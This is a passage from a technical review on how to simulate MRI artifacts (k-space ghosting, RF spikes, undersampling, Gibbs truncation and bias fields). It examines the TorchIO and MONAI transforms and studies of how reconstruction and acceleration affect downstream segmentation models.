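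If the movement is irregular, the copies merge into a smear. According to *Phase-encoded motion artifact*, an entry in the online radiology reference Radiopaedia, readers can recognise a ghost because it lines up with a moving or flowing structure and may have the same shape. Even so, ghosts can hide a lesion or be mistaken for one. Pai and colleagues recommend swapping the phase-encoding and readout directions, which moves the ghosts off the anatomy of interest.

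Breathing can also cause ghosts in tissue that stays still, because it changes the magnetic field. *Spatiotemporal characterization of breathing-induced B0 field fluctuations in the cervical spinal cord* demonstrates this at 7 tesla. The ghosts became stronger as the echo time (the delay between the radio pulse and the readout) increased. This suggests that the field caused them rather than motion, because the phase error from a field change grows with echo time. At echo times of 20 milliseconds and above, ghosting completely corrupted the images.

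### Weakening every R-th line

The usual shortcut multiplies every $R$-th line of k-space by a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and leaves the other lines alone. To see why this makes ghosts, write the multiplier for line $k$, counted from the centre, as

$$m(k)=1-(1-a)\,c(k),\qquad c(k)=\frac1R\sum_{j=0}^{R-1}e^{\,i2\pi jk/R}$$

The function $c(k)$ picks out every $R$-th line. When $k$ is a multiple of $R$, all the terms in the sum are 1 and $c(k)=1$. For any other $k$ the terms cancel, and $c(k)=0$. Each term is also a phase ramp, which shifts the image by $j/R$ of the field of view. The inverse Fourier transform therefore gives

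$$\tilde x(n)=\left(1-\frac{1-a}{R}\right)x(n)\;-\;\frac{1-a}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R-1}x\!\left(n+\frac{jN}{R}\right)$$

The main image has weight $1-(1-a)/R$. The other $R-1$ copies appear at multiples of $1/R$ of the field of view, each with weight $(1-a)/R$. Setting $a$ to zero drops the lines, as undersampling does.

Mielcarz and colleagues fixed $R$ at 3 and lowered $a$ from 0.70 at their mildest level to 0.45 at their strongest. This produces two ghosts, shifted by one third of the field of view in opposite directions, so they overlap the brain in a typical head scan. At $a=0.70$, each ghost has 0.30/3, or 10%, of the original brightness, and the main image keeps 90%. At $a=0.45$, each ghost has about 18%, and the main image keeps about 82%.

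The minus sign in the formula means that the ghosts are subtracted, so they darken the tissue inside the head. Over the black background, the subtraction makes the value negative and taking the magnitude makes it positive, so the ghosts look bright there. If the weakened lines don't include the central one, the ghosts have the same size but a different phase, and may lighten the tissue instead.

### TorchIO's RandomGhosting

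By default, TorchIO's *RandomGhosting* draws a number of ghosts $n$ from 4 to 10, one of the three axes, and an intensity $s$ between 0.5 and 1. It multiplies every $n$-th plane of k-space along the chosen axis by $1-s$, restores the centre (only the central plane by default), inverts the transform and keeps the real part. Here $n$ corresponds to $R$ and $s$ to $1-a$.

Each ghost has a weight of $s/n$, which ranges from 5% to 25% at the default settings. Raising the requested number of ghosts, $n$, makes each one fainter, so $n$ is a poor severity scale. The actual number of ghosts is also one fewer than requested, since $n=4$ gives three ghosts and the original. With $n=1$, the code weakens every plane except the restored one. This blends the image with its own average along the axis and produces no ghosts.

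TorchIO's documentation describes the intensity as relative to the maximum of k-space, but its source code uses it as the fraction removed from each selected plane. On this scale, Mielcarz's five levels run from 0.30 to 0.55, so most of them are below the default range.

Restoring the central plane preserves the average brightness of each row of voxels along the axis. Users can restore more of the centre, which keeps coarse shapes intact and reduces the ghosts to outlines. As with the other settings, a single number sets the top of a range, so 0.2 restores between 0 and 20% of the planes.

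Keeping only the real part of the image can remove some of the ghosts. The code counts planes from the edge of the array, so the pattern of weakened planes may not be symmetric about the centre of k-space. Taking the real part then averages each plane's multiplier with that of its mirror image. On an axis of 256 voxels with $n=4$, the pattern is symmetric and all three ghosts appear. On an axis of 250 voxels, the weakened planes lie at odd distances from the centre and their mirror images are not weakened. Averaging therefore weakens every odd plane by half as much, giving a pattern with a period of 2, and only the ghost half a field of view away remains. All the ghosts appear whenever half the number of voxels along the axis is a multiple of $n$, so it is worth padding scans to a suitable size before comparing them.

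TorchIO version 2, labeled an experimental pre-release, shortens the name of its ghosting transform to *Ghosting*. The transform's default intensity is zero, so it does nothing until the user sets a value.

### Why these ghosts are only a recipe

Pérez-García and colleagues cite patient movement as the reason for simulating ghosts, but RandomGhosting does not simulate movement. Mielcarz and colleagues call their version "periodic k-space ghosting" and say that it is not a complete physical simulation because it does not model changes in head position over time.

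The biggest difference from a real scan is that RandomGhosting copies everything, including the skull, because it weakens whole lines of k-space. A pulsing artery produces ghosts of only the artery. A faint copy of the entire head poses a different problem from a small bright ghost of an artery, which a model could easily mistake for a lesion. A lesion detector that copes with RandomGhosting may therefore still fail on a ghosted artery.

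The strengths differ too. A smooth pulsation, as in the artery example, gives one ghost on each side, while the recipe's abrupt on-off pattern gives $R-1$ ghosts of equal strength. Weakening lines also removes signal, unlike a shift. For a single bright point with $R=3$ and $a=0.45$, the squared magnitudes add up to 0.73 instead of 1.

The recipe also doesn't account for the scan's timing. With a TR of half a second and lines collected in order, weakening every fourth to tenth line corresponds to motion that repeats every 2 to 5 seconds, about the pace of breathing. With a longer TR, the same setting would correspond to motion that repeats more slowly.

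Moratal and colleagues' teaching program is cruder still. It imitates patient movement by removing randomly chosen lines, without adding phase shifts. The irregular gaps produce a diffuse disturbance rather than separate ghosts.

For pulsation, a better simulator would multiply only the artery's k-space by the cosine and then add the k-space of everything else:

$$S'(k)=S_{\text{rest}}(k)+\big(1+b\cos(2\pi k/P)\big)\,S_{\text{artery}}(k)$$

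This needs an outline of the artery, a heart rate and the scan's TR, but hardly any more computation.

### How one bad sample makes stripes

Spikes come from short bursts of radio-frequency noise. Campbell-Washburn, Atkinson and colleagues (2015), in *Using the robust principal component analysis algorithm to remove RF spike artifacts*, list loose connections in the coils, poor shielding, faulty insulation, low humidity and the patient's clothing as possible causes. Spikes are especially likely in scans that drive the gradients hard, because the hardware vibrates. The source is hard to find, so hospitals sometimes keep scanning despite the fault.

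An error in one k-space sample adds one wave to the image. If the burst adds a value of size $A$ and phase $\varphi$ at position $\mathbf k_0$, the image becomes

$$\tilde I(\mathbf r)=I(\mathbf r)+\frac{A}{V}\,e^{\,i(2\pi\mathbf k_0\cdot\mathbf r+\varphi)}$$

where $V$ is the number of voxels. The real part of the added term is a cosine, which looks like a set of parallel stripes. They are $1/|\mathbf k_0|$ apart and run at right angles to the line from the centre of k-space to the spike. Their contrast is proportional to $A$.

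For example, in an image 256 mm wide with 1 mm pixels, neighbouring samples are 1/256 cycles per millimetre apart. A spike 3 samples to the right of the centre and 4 up is 5 samples away and gives stripes 51 mm apart. A spike 30 to the right and 40 up gives stripes at the same angle but only 5 mm apart. Several spikes give crossing stripes, which is why radiologists also call this a herringbone or corduroy artifact.

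### TorchIO's RandomSpike

TorchIO's *RandomSpike* lets users set the number of spikes and their intensity. By default, it adds one spike with an intensity $r$ between 1 and 3, relative to the maximum of the spectrum. For an ordinary magnitude image, that maximum is the central entry, which equals the sum of all the voxels. The inverse Fourier transform divides by the number of voxels $V$, so the stripes have an amplitude of $r$ times the average brightness of the volume.

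That average includes the air, so if the head fills a third of the volume, the default stripes swing by between 33% and 100% of the average tissue brightness. Cropping the scan tightly around the head makes the stripes stronger at the same setting. Many pipelines subtract the mean, which sets the central entry to zero. If this is done first, $r$ is relative to a smaller entry and the stripes are weaker, so a tester should add the spikes before normalising the image. Mielcarz and colleagues used two spikes at 0.45 to 1.05 times the maximum, so each spike at their strongest level is about as large as the weakest that RandomSpike adds by default.

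RandomSpike places the spike anywhere in k-space with equal probability. Most of a cube's volume is far from its centre, so about 93% of spikes in a scan with cubic voxels produce stripes less than four voxels apart. Broad bands are rare, but in version 1 a user can produce them by setting the spike's position with the non-random Spike class.

TorchIO adds a single spike but keeps only the real part of the image, which has the same effect as splitting the spike equally between its original position and the mirror position. The output is therefore a pure cosine, at half the strength that two full spikes would give. According to a comment in the source code, the developers left out the mirror spike needed for a pure cosine because a single spike better represents the real fault. *KSpaceSpikeNoise*, in the general image-augmentation library Albumentations, adds the mirror spike explicitly and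 produces the same kind of pattern.

Taking the magnitude would preserve the difference. A single spike still produces stripes where the tissue is bright, but over black air the added wave has the same magnitude everywhere, so the background turns an even grey. With the real part, the stripes continue across the air and half of them are negative.

Real spikes often affect more than a single sample. In a kidney scan that Campbell-Washburn and colleagues made with a faulty coil, vibration produced a pattern of spikes that repeated from one phase-encoding line to the next. When they introduced radio noise into the scanner room during a brain scan, the spikes appeared as runs of high values along the readout lines. In their simulations, each spike rises and decays along the readout direction. Adding this to RandomSpike would be an easy improvement.

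The number of affected slices can also be wrong. Many scanners collect a brain as separate 2D slices, each with its own k-space, so one short burst puts stripes on one slice. TorchIO transforms the whole volume at once, so its stripes run through every slice. TorchIO's *Spike*, the version 2 replacement, also puts the spikes in the same relative position in all of a patient's images, although a random burst is unlikely to hit the same sample in two scans.

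In *Radon-Guided Wavelet-Domain Attention U-Net for Periodic Artifact Suppression in Brain MRI*, Rios-Perez, Sanchez-Torres and colleagues (2026) simulate stripes slice by slice. They copy a square 3 to 13 samples wide from the centre of k-space, scale it and paste it up to 30 samples away. Moving a patch of k-space multiplies the corresponding image by a wave, which produces a blurred, striped copy of the head. The stripes are strongest over bright tissue and fade out in the air. Stripes from radio interference wouldn't follow the head in this way, because the interference doesn't depend on the anatomy.

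## Simulating undersampling and truncated k-space

Undersampling deliberately leaves k-space incomplete to shorten the scan, whereas spikes and ghosts are faults. Collecting a quarter of the phase-encoding lines takes about a quarter of the time. *SKM-TEA* (Desai, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) mentions a public set of fully sampled 3D knee scans that took more than 40 minutes each, which few patients would tolerate. *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* (Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues, 2026) describes fourfold to eightfold acceleration as now routine.

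The acceleration factor is the number of lines in full k-space divided by the number collected. If 64 of 256 lines are collected, it is 4. Most sampling patterns, or masks, keep a solid block of lines at the centre, because those lines carry the contrast and coarse shapes. If the block is 8% of k-space, it takes up 20 of the 64 lines, and the other 44 are spread over the remaining 236 positions.

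The acceleration factor is easy to get wrong. A program that keeps every fourth line and then adds the central block collects 79 lines, so its true acceleration is 3.2, not 4. Reporting the number of lines collected avoids the problem.

To simulate undersampling, a tester takes a complete k-space and sets the unwanted lines to zero. The documentation of ATOMMIC, a toolkit for MRI reconstruction and analysis, calls this retrospective undersampling. In prospective undersampling, the scanner never collects the lines. The documentation models both as

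$$y=PFx+n$$

where $x$ is the image, $F$ the Fourier transform, $P$ the mask, $n$ the noise and $y$ the data that remain. A retrospective test keeps whatever motion occurred during the original long scan, whereas a patient in a truly accelerated scan has less time to move.

### Filling the gaps with zeros

The simplest way to make an image from incomplete k-space is to fill the gaps with zeros and apply the inverse Fourier transform. The artifacts then depend only on the mask and the anatomy.

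Keeping every second line gives two overlapping copies of the head, each at half strength and half a field of view apart:

$$\tilde x(n)=\tfrac12\,x(n)+\tfrac12\,x\!\left(n+\tfrac N2\right)$$

This follows from the ghosting section's formula for weakened lines, with those lines set to zero. More generally, keeping every $R$-th line gives $R$ copies, each with $1/R$ of the brightness. With $R = 2$, a head that spans 180 pixels of a 256-pixel-wide image overlaps its copy across 104 pixels. Radiologists call this overlap aliasing, or wrap-around.

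Fully sampling the centre of k-space makes the aliasing milder. The coarse shapes then appear once, at full strength, and only the fine detail from the outer lines is duplicated at half strength, so the second head appears as a faint outline.

Choosing the lines at random spreads the error out. For a single bright pixel of value 1, keeping 64 of the 256 lines at random reduces the pixel to 0.25 and adds an error of about 0.027, or 11% of the new peak, to every other pixel in its column. With regular spacing, the same total error energy goes into three copies of the pixel, each also at 0.25. In a real slice, the errors from all the bright pixels in a column add up to streaks that look rather like noise. But the streaks run along the phase-encoding direction and, unlike scanner noise, are identical whenever the anatomy and mask are the same. In 3D scans, the mask can skip points in two phase-encoding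 directions, which spreads the error over a plane and makes it look more like noise.

Some scanners collect k-space as spokes through the centre instead of parallel lines. The spokes are dense in the middle and sparse towards the edge, so undersampling preserves coarse shapes better than fine detail. With 100 spokes on a 256-point grid, adjacent spokes are within one grid step of each other only out to 32 steps from the centre, a quarter of the way to the edge. The gaps beyond that produce straight streaks that radiate from small bright objects in a star pattern. Closing every gap takes 402 spokes, so "fourfold acceleration" of a radial scan could mean about 100 spokes, or 64 if the comparison is with 256 parallel lines.

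### One mask, four reconstructions

Hospitals rarely use zero-filled images. Their scanners estimate the missing data, and any errors in the estimate remain in the image the model receives. Depending on the reconstruction method, the same mask can produce overlapping copies of the head, patchy noise, a smooth image or a convincing image with a lesion missing. A stress test therefore needs to specify the reconstruction method, which matters more than the mask.

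Parallel imaging uses the differences in sensitivity between the receive coils. Suppose that with every second line missing, two points of brightness $a=100$ and $b=50$ land on the same pixel. Coil 1 has sensitivity 0.9 at the first point and 0.3 at the other, while coil 2 has 0.2 and 0.8. After doubling to undo the halving, the two coils read

$$0.9a+0.3b=105,\qquad 0.2a+0.8b=60$$

The only solution is $a=100$ and $b=50$, so the copies separate and the double head disappears.

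Solving for $a$ this way amplifies noise. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the error in $a$ has a standard deviation of 1.3. It would be 3.3 if coil 2's sensitivities were 0.7 and 0.4, which are closer to coil 1's. The noise is therefore worst where the coils are hardest to tell apart, often deep in the body. Simulating this effect requires data from the separate coils or invented sensitivity maps, because a stored magnitude image contains neither.

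Compressed sensing instead relies on the fact that medical images are compressible. It looks for the image that fits the collected data and is also simple:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\;\|Ax-y\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\Psi x\|_1$$

Here $A$ applies the coil sensitivities, the Fourier transform and the mask, $\Psi$ measures complexity (for example, the differences between neighbouring pixels), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the complexity term. The method needs irregular sampling, which produces noise-like streaks. These make the image more complex, so the second term removes them. It doesn't remove the clean ghosts that regular sampling produces, because a ghost is about as simple as the head it copies. If $\lambda$ is too large, the result has flat, cartoon-like patches. Kc (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, notes that medical professionals can often recognise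 such artifacts as imaging errors.

Errors from learned reconstruction are harder to recognise. In the simplest version, a U-Net (a common image-to-image network) learns to turn zero-filled images into fully sampled ones. Training usually minimises the average squared or absolute error, which encourages smoothing. Suppose ten patients give the same undersampled data, but nine have healthy tissue and one has a lesion of contrast 100. The network minimises squared error by drawing a faint smudge of contrast 10 in all ten images. Generative networks avoid the smudge by drawing one plausible image, but that image will usually show healthy tissue.

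Other networks check their output against the scanner's data. Unrolled networks alternate between cleaning the image and making it match the measured k-space. *Simultaneous Image Quality Improvement and Artefacts Correction in Accelerated MRI* (2025) describes a two-part design in which one network predicts the missing lines, the program puts the measured lines back in place, and another network cleans the resulting image. Matching the data rules out many errors, but not all.

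Kc distinguishes additive hallucinations, which are false structures, from subtractive ones, where real structures disappear. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces an example of each from earlier work. In the first, a brain has an extra groove in its surface, and in the second, a torn meniscus (a pad of cartilage in the knee) looks intact.

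No reconstruction method can rule out these errors from the data alone, because some details don't affect the collected lines. If a scan uses one coil and collects every second line, a bright spot at one pixel and an equally dark spot half a field of view away cancel in every collected line, so the scanner records the same data with or without them. Extra coils would reveal this pair, but at high acceleration other details still barely affect the data. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) demonstrates this with brain scans, where a U-Net produced nearly the same image whether or not such a detail had been added.

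Even the reference image may be partly an estimate. The scanners in SKM-TEA collected the knee data with twofold parallel imaging, and software estimated the missing k-space samples before Desai and colleagues treated the data as fully sampled. They supply fixed undersampling masks for six acceleration factors from 4 to 16, so different groups can at least test with the same samples missing.

### What acceleration does to downstream models

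Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner (2025) give the best comparison of reconstructions on one task in *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods for the Segmentation*. They used 299 knee scans with raw multi-coil data and expert outlines of the bones and cartilage. They trained a new segmentation network for each combination of acceleration factor and reconstruction method. They also scored the images with PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures closeness to the fully sampled image in decibels. A drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error.

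| Reconstruction | PSNR 8× | PSNR 32× | PSNR 128× | Dice 8× | Dice 32× | Dice 128× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filled | 35.0 | 32.5 | 30.2 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.901 |
| Compressed sensing | 37.5 | 33.1 | 29.5 | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.909 |
| U-Net | 37.6 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.910 |

The Dice score on fully sampled scans was 0.943, so dropping 31 of every 32 samples lowered it by about 0.01. At 128× acceleration, compressed sensing matched the U-Net's Dice score even though its PSNR was 3.3 decibels lower. Among images from the same method, the rank correlation between PSNR and Dice was between 0 and −0.20. Both scores fall as acceleration rises, so PSNR can separate mild from severe undersampling, but it is a poor way to choose between reconstructions or to predict which patients will get a bad segmentation.

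On the sharper SKM-TEA scans, an unrolled network gave the best segmentations, with a Dice score of 0.843 at 16× acceleration compared with 0.854 without acceleration. The differences between methods were also small. Morshuis and colleagues suggest that agreement with the measured data helps segmentation more than a close visual match.

This benchmark measures how much useful information remains despite the artifacts, which isn't quite what a stress test measures. Each network was tested on artifacts it had trained on. A model already in use in a hospital might do much worse, because it wouldn't have trained on them.

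Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, ran a test closer to that situation. They trained a tumour-segmentation network on clean brain scans. Without changing it, they then applied radial masks at 4×, 8× and 16× and reconstructed the images with a U-Net, a generative adversarial network or a diffusion model. PSNR fell by more than 10 decibels, but Dice changed by no more than about 3%. Models that predicted tumour type and grade were similarly stable. The k-space came from stored images and had no added measurement noise, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

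Breast lesions are a clear counterexample. Rotkopf and colleagues measured Dice on real scanner data from 63 examinations with confirmed cancer. An ordinary segmentation network working on zero-filled magnitude images scored 0.52 without acceleration, 0.45 at 4× and 0.07 at 16×. At 16× it found no part of the lesion in 73% of patients, and at 32× it failed in all of them. Its training had included randomly undersampled scans, so unfamiliarity with undersampling doesn't explain the drop.

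Rotkopf and colleagues also built a hybrid network that processes k-space, applies a fixed inverse Fourier transform, and then processes the image. It scored 0.23 at 16×, so the missing lines don't fully explain the ordinary network's lower score. The collected data still held information about the lesions that the ordinary network couldn't extract from the aliased images. The hybrid needs about nine times as much computation.

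Several differences between the studies could explain why the brain tumour results held up at 16× undersampling when the breast lesion results didn't. The brain study used learned reconstruction and radial masks, while the breast study used zero-filling and skipped parallel lines. The targets also differ, since bones and most gliomas are larger than many breast lesions. No study here varies these factors one at a time. I suspect both target size and reconstruction matter. If so, a good Dice score on a large structure is weak evidence about performance on small ones.

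Reconstruction can do the most harm to small findings. *End-to-End AI-based MRI Reconstruction and Lesion Detection Pipeline* (2021) notes that in public reconstruction contests, deep-learning methods often lost meniscus tears despite good overall scores. Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Mind the Detail*, using a detector for the ten most common knee abnormalities in *fastMRI+* (2021), a set of expert labels for public raw MRI data. The initial reconstructions were often so smooth that damaged cartilage or a sprained ligament disappeared. The researchers then generated alternative images that fitted the same measured data but differed as much as possible in suspicious regions. With three such images per scan, the detector missed fewer abnormalities than with three ordinary reconstructions, and its average precision was as good or better, so the initial reconstructions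 had concealed abnormalities that were consistent with the measured data.

Studies of truly accelerated scans are rarer. In *Deep learning-based reconstruction for three-dimensional volumetric brain MRI*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten volunteers a scan lasting 9 minutes 16 seconds, then compressed-sensing scans lasting about 4 and 2 minutes. Without deep learning reconstruction, the radiologists' median rating of overall quality fell from 5 to 3 on the fastest scan. The volumes measured by an automatic segmentation tool, including hippocampal volume, did not differ significantly.

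That is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because the statistical tests treated the scans as if they came from different people. Natural variation between brains could therefore hide a small shift. Hippocampal volume varied between volunteers by about 16% of its average, so a test of that kind on ten people would not reliably detect a change of a few per cent.

Reconstruction alone can cause a change of that size. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AIR™ Recon DL*, reconstructed the same raw data from 74 healthy adults with a manufacturer's conventional software and with its deep-learning software. The deep-learning images looked better, but the hippocampus measured about 4% larger on each side, and cortical thickness differed in 124 of 148 regions. Nobody knows which volume is closer to the truth, but if a study switches software halfway through, researchers could mistake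 the shift for a change in the brain.

Image scores are also poor predictors of error in tissue measurements. Desai and colleagues used reconstructed knee scans to estimate T2, a relaxation time in milliseconds that is sensitive to cartilage degeneration. At 6× undersampling, an unrolled network beat a U-Net by 3.5 decibels on the first of the two images that each scan produces. In the cartilage behind the kneecap, its T2 error was 0.56 ms, compared with 2.19 ms for the U-Net, but in the meniscus the errors were much closer, at 2.48 and 2.70 ms. Across all their models, the correlation between image scores and T2 error was at most 0.52 in absolute value. Desai and colleagues call this very weak, although 0.52 is closer to moderate.

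### Truncation and the 9% overshoot

Truncation removes the outer part of k-space and leaves the centre intact. Every scan truncates k-space to some extent because the scanner has to stop at some highest frequency $K$, and simulators increase the truncation by lowering $K$.

Along one direction, truncation multiplies k-space by a window that is 1 between $-K$ and $K$ and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying in k-space amounts to convolving the image, so every point spreads into the inverse Fourier transform of the window:

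$$h(r)=\int_{-K}^{K}e^{\,i2\pi kr}\,dk=\frac{\sin(2\pi Kr)}{\pi r}$$

Truncating k-space convolves the image with a sinc function, which has a central peak and ripples that shrink on either side. The width of the peak blurs the image, and the ripples cause Gibbs ringing.

For an edge where brightness jumps from 0 to 1 at $r=0$, adding up the spread from all the bright points gives

$$s(r)=\frac12+\frac1\pi\int_0^{2\pi Kr}\frac{\sin t}{t}\,dt$$

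The integrand changes sign at $t=\pi$, so the first and highest peak is at $r=1/(2K)$, which is one pixel from the edge at the truncated scan's resolution. The integral there is 1.852, so $s=0.5+1.852/\pi=1.089$, an overshoot of about 9%. The next ripple dips to 0.951.

Collecting more lines makes the ripples narrower and moves them closer to the edge, but the first ripple stays just as high because its height doesn't depend on $K$. On the dark side of the edge, the curve dips to −0.089, which appears in a magnitude image as a faint bright band. In the spinal cord, ripples from the two edges can look like a fluid-filled cavity.

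Mielcarz and colleagues simulate truncation by keeping between 169 and 107 central samples along an axis, which is 70% to 45% of the samples in the brain-tumour scans' usual 240-voxel format. Segmentations stayed fairly consistent, as might be expected when the coarse shapes survive, but one of the five encoders tested produced almost unrelated representations of the clean and truncated scans.

MONAI supplies truncation as GibbsNoise, with a random version called RandGibbsNoise. Despite the name, it adds no noise. It Fourier-transforms the image, keeps only the samples within a distance

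$$r=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\,N_{\max}$$

of the centre, where $N_{\max}$ is the longest side of the array, and takes the real part of the inverse transform. The setting $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1.

In a square image, $\alpha$ below 0.29 removes only the corners of k-space, so the default of 0.1 has little visible effect. Matching Mielcarz's range along an axis requires $\alpha$ from about 0.50 to 0.68. In a cubic volume, $\alpha=0$ already removes about 3.5% of the samples, because the corners of a cube lie farther from the centre than those of a square. The round cutoff causes ringing in all directions, whereas a scanner with fewer phase-encoding lines produces it mainly along one direction.

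### Ready-made undersampling

MONAI also has two masks for undersampling, RandomKspaceMask and EquispacedKspaceMask. The user sets the acceleration factor and the fraction of the centre to keep. Both masks expect k-space as input, so testers with ordinary images have to Fourier-transform them first. For 3D data, MONAI skips samples along the last axis of the array, so the direction of the artifact depends on the file's layout, as with RandomMotion.

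TorchIO version 1 has no undersampling transform. RandomGhosting comes close with the number of ghosts set to 2 and the intensity to 1, which drops every second k-space plane except the one it restores at the centre. Setting more ghosts drops fewer planes, so this method cannot exceed twofold acceleration. RandomAnisotropy lowers the resolution along one axis by downsampling the image and enlarging it again, which resembles the blur of truncation but doesn't reproduce a sharp cutoff in k-space.

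For both libraries, the tester still has to choose a reconstruction. Applying a mask to a stored image and filling the gaps with zeros takes a few lines of code, but the result doesn't look like most accelerated hospital scans. With raw multi-coil data, the tester can run the hospital's own reconstruction and pass its output to the model.

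## Simulating bias fields

A program can add a bias field without modifying k-space, by multiplying each voxel by a gain that varies gradually across the image. The hard parts are choosing realistic gains and making sure preprocessing doesn't remove the field before the scan reaches the model.

### Where uneven brightness comes from

The receive coils and the radio pulse both make brightness vary across the image. The coils are most sensitive to the tissue nearest to them, so the surface looks brighter. The transmitted field varies from place to place, and so does the flip angle, which is the angle by which the pulse tips nuclei. *Technical challenges in establishing local native T1 reference ranges in cardiac MRI* gives the example of a flip angle set to 35° that comes out as 30° in some regions and 40° in others. In the simplest kind of scan, the signal is proportional to the sine of the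 flip angle, so the 40° region would be 29% brighter than the 30° region.

The patient's own body makes this worse. Webb, Shchelokova and colleagues (2022), in *Novel materials in magnetic resonance imaging*, explain that radio waves are shorter inside tissue than in air:

$$\lambda=\frac{c}{f\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $f$ the scanner's frequency and $\varepsilon_r$ the tissue's relative permittivity. The frequency is proportional to the magnetic field. With a permittivity of 60, a rough value for soft tissue, the wavelength is 61 cm at 1.5 tesla, 30 cm at 3 tesla and 13 cm at 7 tesla. When the wavelength is similar to the width of the body part, the waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. This happens in the chest and abdomen at 3 tesla and in the head at 7 tesla, where the transmit field is strong in the centre of the brain and weak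 around the temporal lobes. *Easy‐to‐use B1+ shims for human brain imaging at 7 T* lists the cerebellum among the worst-affected regions. Tissue also conducts electricity, which weakens the waves as they travel inwards and offsets some of the central brightening in the abdomen.

The radio fields are the main cause of bias fields, although Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the artifact to unevenness in the static magnetic field. An uneven static field mostly distorts the image or destroys signal. TorchIO's code works the same way whatever the cause, but the coils and the body matter when a tester decides where to put the dark regions.

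### Why multiplication works

The standard model, which Tustison, Avants and colleagues (2010), in *N4ITK*, use for their correction software, is

$$v(\mathbf r)=u(\mathbf r)\,f(\mathbf r)+n(\mathbf r)$$

where $v$ is the observed image, $u$ the true image, $f$ the bias field and $n$ the noise.

The cause is physical, yet the model applies to the finished image. In the signal equation for a receive coil, the sensitivity $c_j(\mathbf r)$ multiplies the tissue signal $\rho(\mathbf r)$ before the Fourier transform. The inverse transform therefore returns the product $c_j\rho$, just as if someone had multiplied the image afterwards. Combining the coils by the square root of the sum of squares keeps this form:

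$$\sqrt{\sum_j |c_j\,\rho|^2}=|\rho|\,\sqrt{\sum_j|c_j|^2}$$

The bias field applies directly to the magnitude image, so simulating it doesn't require the phase and coil data whose absence makes motion hard to simulate.

The noise does matter. In a real scan $n$ doesn't shrink where the coils are less sensitive, so dark regions are also noisier relative to their signal. A generator starts from a stored scan that already contains noise, and multiplies both:

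$$f\,(u+n)=fu+fn$$

Where the gain $f$ is 0.5, a real scan has half the signal-to-noise ratio, while the simulated scan keeps its original ratio. Correction software that divides by the field then restores the simulated scan perfectly but doubles the noise in the real one. Where $f$ is below 1, a tester can correct the simulated noise by adding independent noise with variance $(1-f^2)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original noise. This works well in tissue, where noise in a magnitude image is close to Gaussian.

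### When the contrast changes too

Uneven excitation is not just a multiplication, because the flip angle also affects how strongly the image separates one tissue from another. For a common type of fast scan (a spoiled gradient echo), the signal is

$$S\propto \sin\alpha\;\frac{1-E}{1-E\cos\alpha},\qquad E=e^{-\text{TR}/T_1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the flip angle and $T_1$ is the time the tissue takes to recover after a pulse. Suppose TR is 20 ms, and $T_1$ is 800 ms in white matter and 1300 ms in grey matter. At 10°, white matter is 24% brighter than grey matter, ignoring their different water content. At 5° it is only 8% brighter. A smooth field gives two neighbouring voxels almost the same gain, so it cannot turn a difference of 24% into one of 8%.

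Webb and colleagues encountered this problem when their hospital in Leiden installed a 7 tesla scanner in 2007. The images had little contrast in part of the cerebellum, and radiologists found the variation across each image unfamiliar and trusted the images less.

Dividing by a field can't fully undo such effects either. *Radiofrequency Bias Correction of Magnetization Prepared Rapid Gradient Echo MRI* describes 7 tesla brain scans divided by a separate reference scan. The division made the images more uniform, but the centre of the brain stayed too bright when the reference used a flip angle of 6°. White matter was most uniform at 3°. As of 2014, according to *Robust T1-Weighted Structural Brain Imaging and Morphometry at 7T Using MP2RAGE*, the usual algorithms did not correct these variations well at field strengths above 3 tesla.

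All the generators below only multiply the image by a bias field. This is adequate for head scans at 1.5 tesla, and probably for most at 3 tesla, but it captures only part of the artifact in abdominal scans at 3 tesla or head scans at 7 tesla. A better simulator for those cases would compute the signal from maps of tissue properties and flip angles.

### TorchIO's random polynomials

TorchIO's *RandomBiasField* draws a random polynomial and takes its exponential:

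$$f(x,y,z)=\exp\Big(\sum_{i+j+k\le 3}c_{ijk}\,x^i y^j z^k\Big)$$

The coordinates run from −1 to 1 along each side of the volume. The default order of 3 gives 20 coefficients, each drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The exponential keeps the gain positive.

In one dimension with a single coefficient, the field is $\exp(0.5x)$. It is 0.61 at the left edge, 1 in the middle and 1.65 at the right edge. White matter with a true brightness of 100 would appear as 61 at the left edge and 165 at the right.

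The full polynomial can be much stronger because it adds up 20 terms. In a corner of the volume, every power of $x$, $y$ and $z$ is 1 or −1, so the exponent has a standard deviation of 1.29. One standard deviation multiplies or divides the intensity by 3.6. Halfway to the corner, the factor is about 1.5. At the centre, only the constant term remains, and it isn't really a bias field because it brightens or darkens the whole scan equally.

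The field is strongest in the corners of the image, but most corners contain only air, so its strongest part usually has little visible effect. The field's coordinates stretch to fit the array, whatever its size in millimetres. Cropping the scan tightly around the head therefore puts tissue where the field is strongest and steepest, which makes the test harder at the same settings.

In version 2 of TorchIO, *BiasField* uses a different generator. It fills a coarse grid with Gaussian random numbers, enlarges it to the size of the image by linear interpolation and takes the exponential. The method comes from SynthSeg, a brain segmentation network designed to work on scans of any contrast. At the default scale of 0.025, a 256-voxel axis gets about six random values, roughly 40 mm apart if the voxels are 1 mm wide. With the default standard deviation of 0.5, the field typically differs by a factor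 of two between neighbouring grid points.

That field is much bumpier than any a cubic polynomial can produce. It may be useful for training, where variety matters more than realism, but a twofold change over 40 mm would be extreme for a head scan at 1.5 tesla. Lowering the scale makes the field smoother. As with motion, test results from versions 1 and 2 aren't comparable, even if both are labelled "TorchIO bias field, 0.5".

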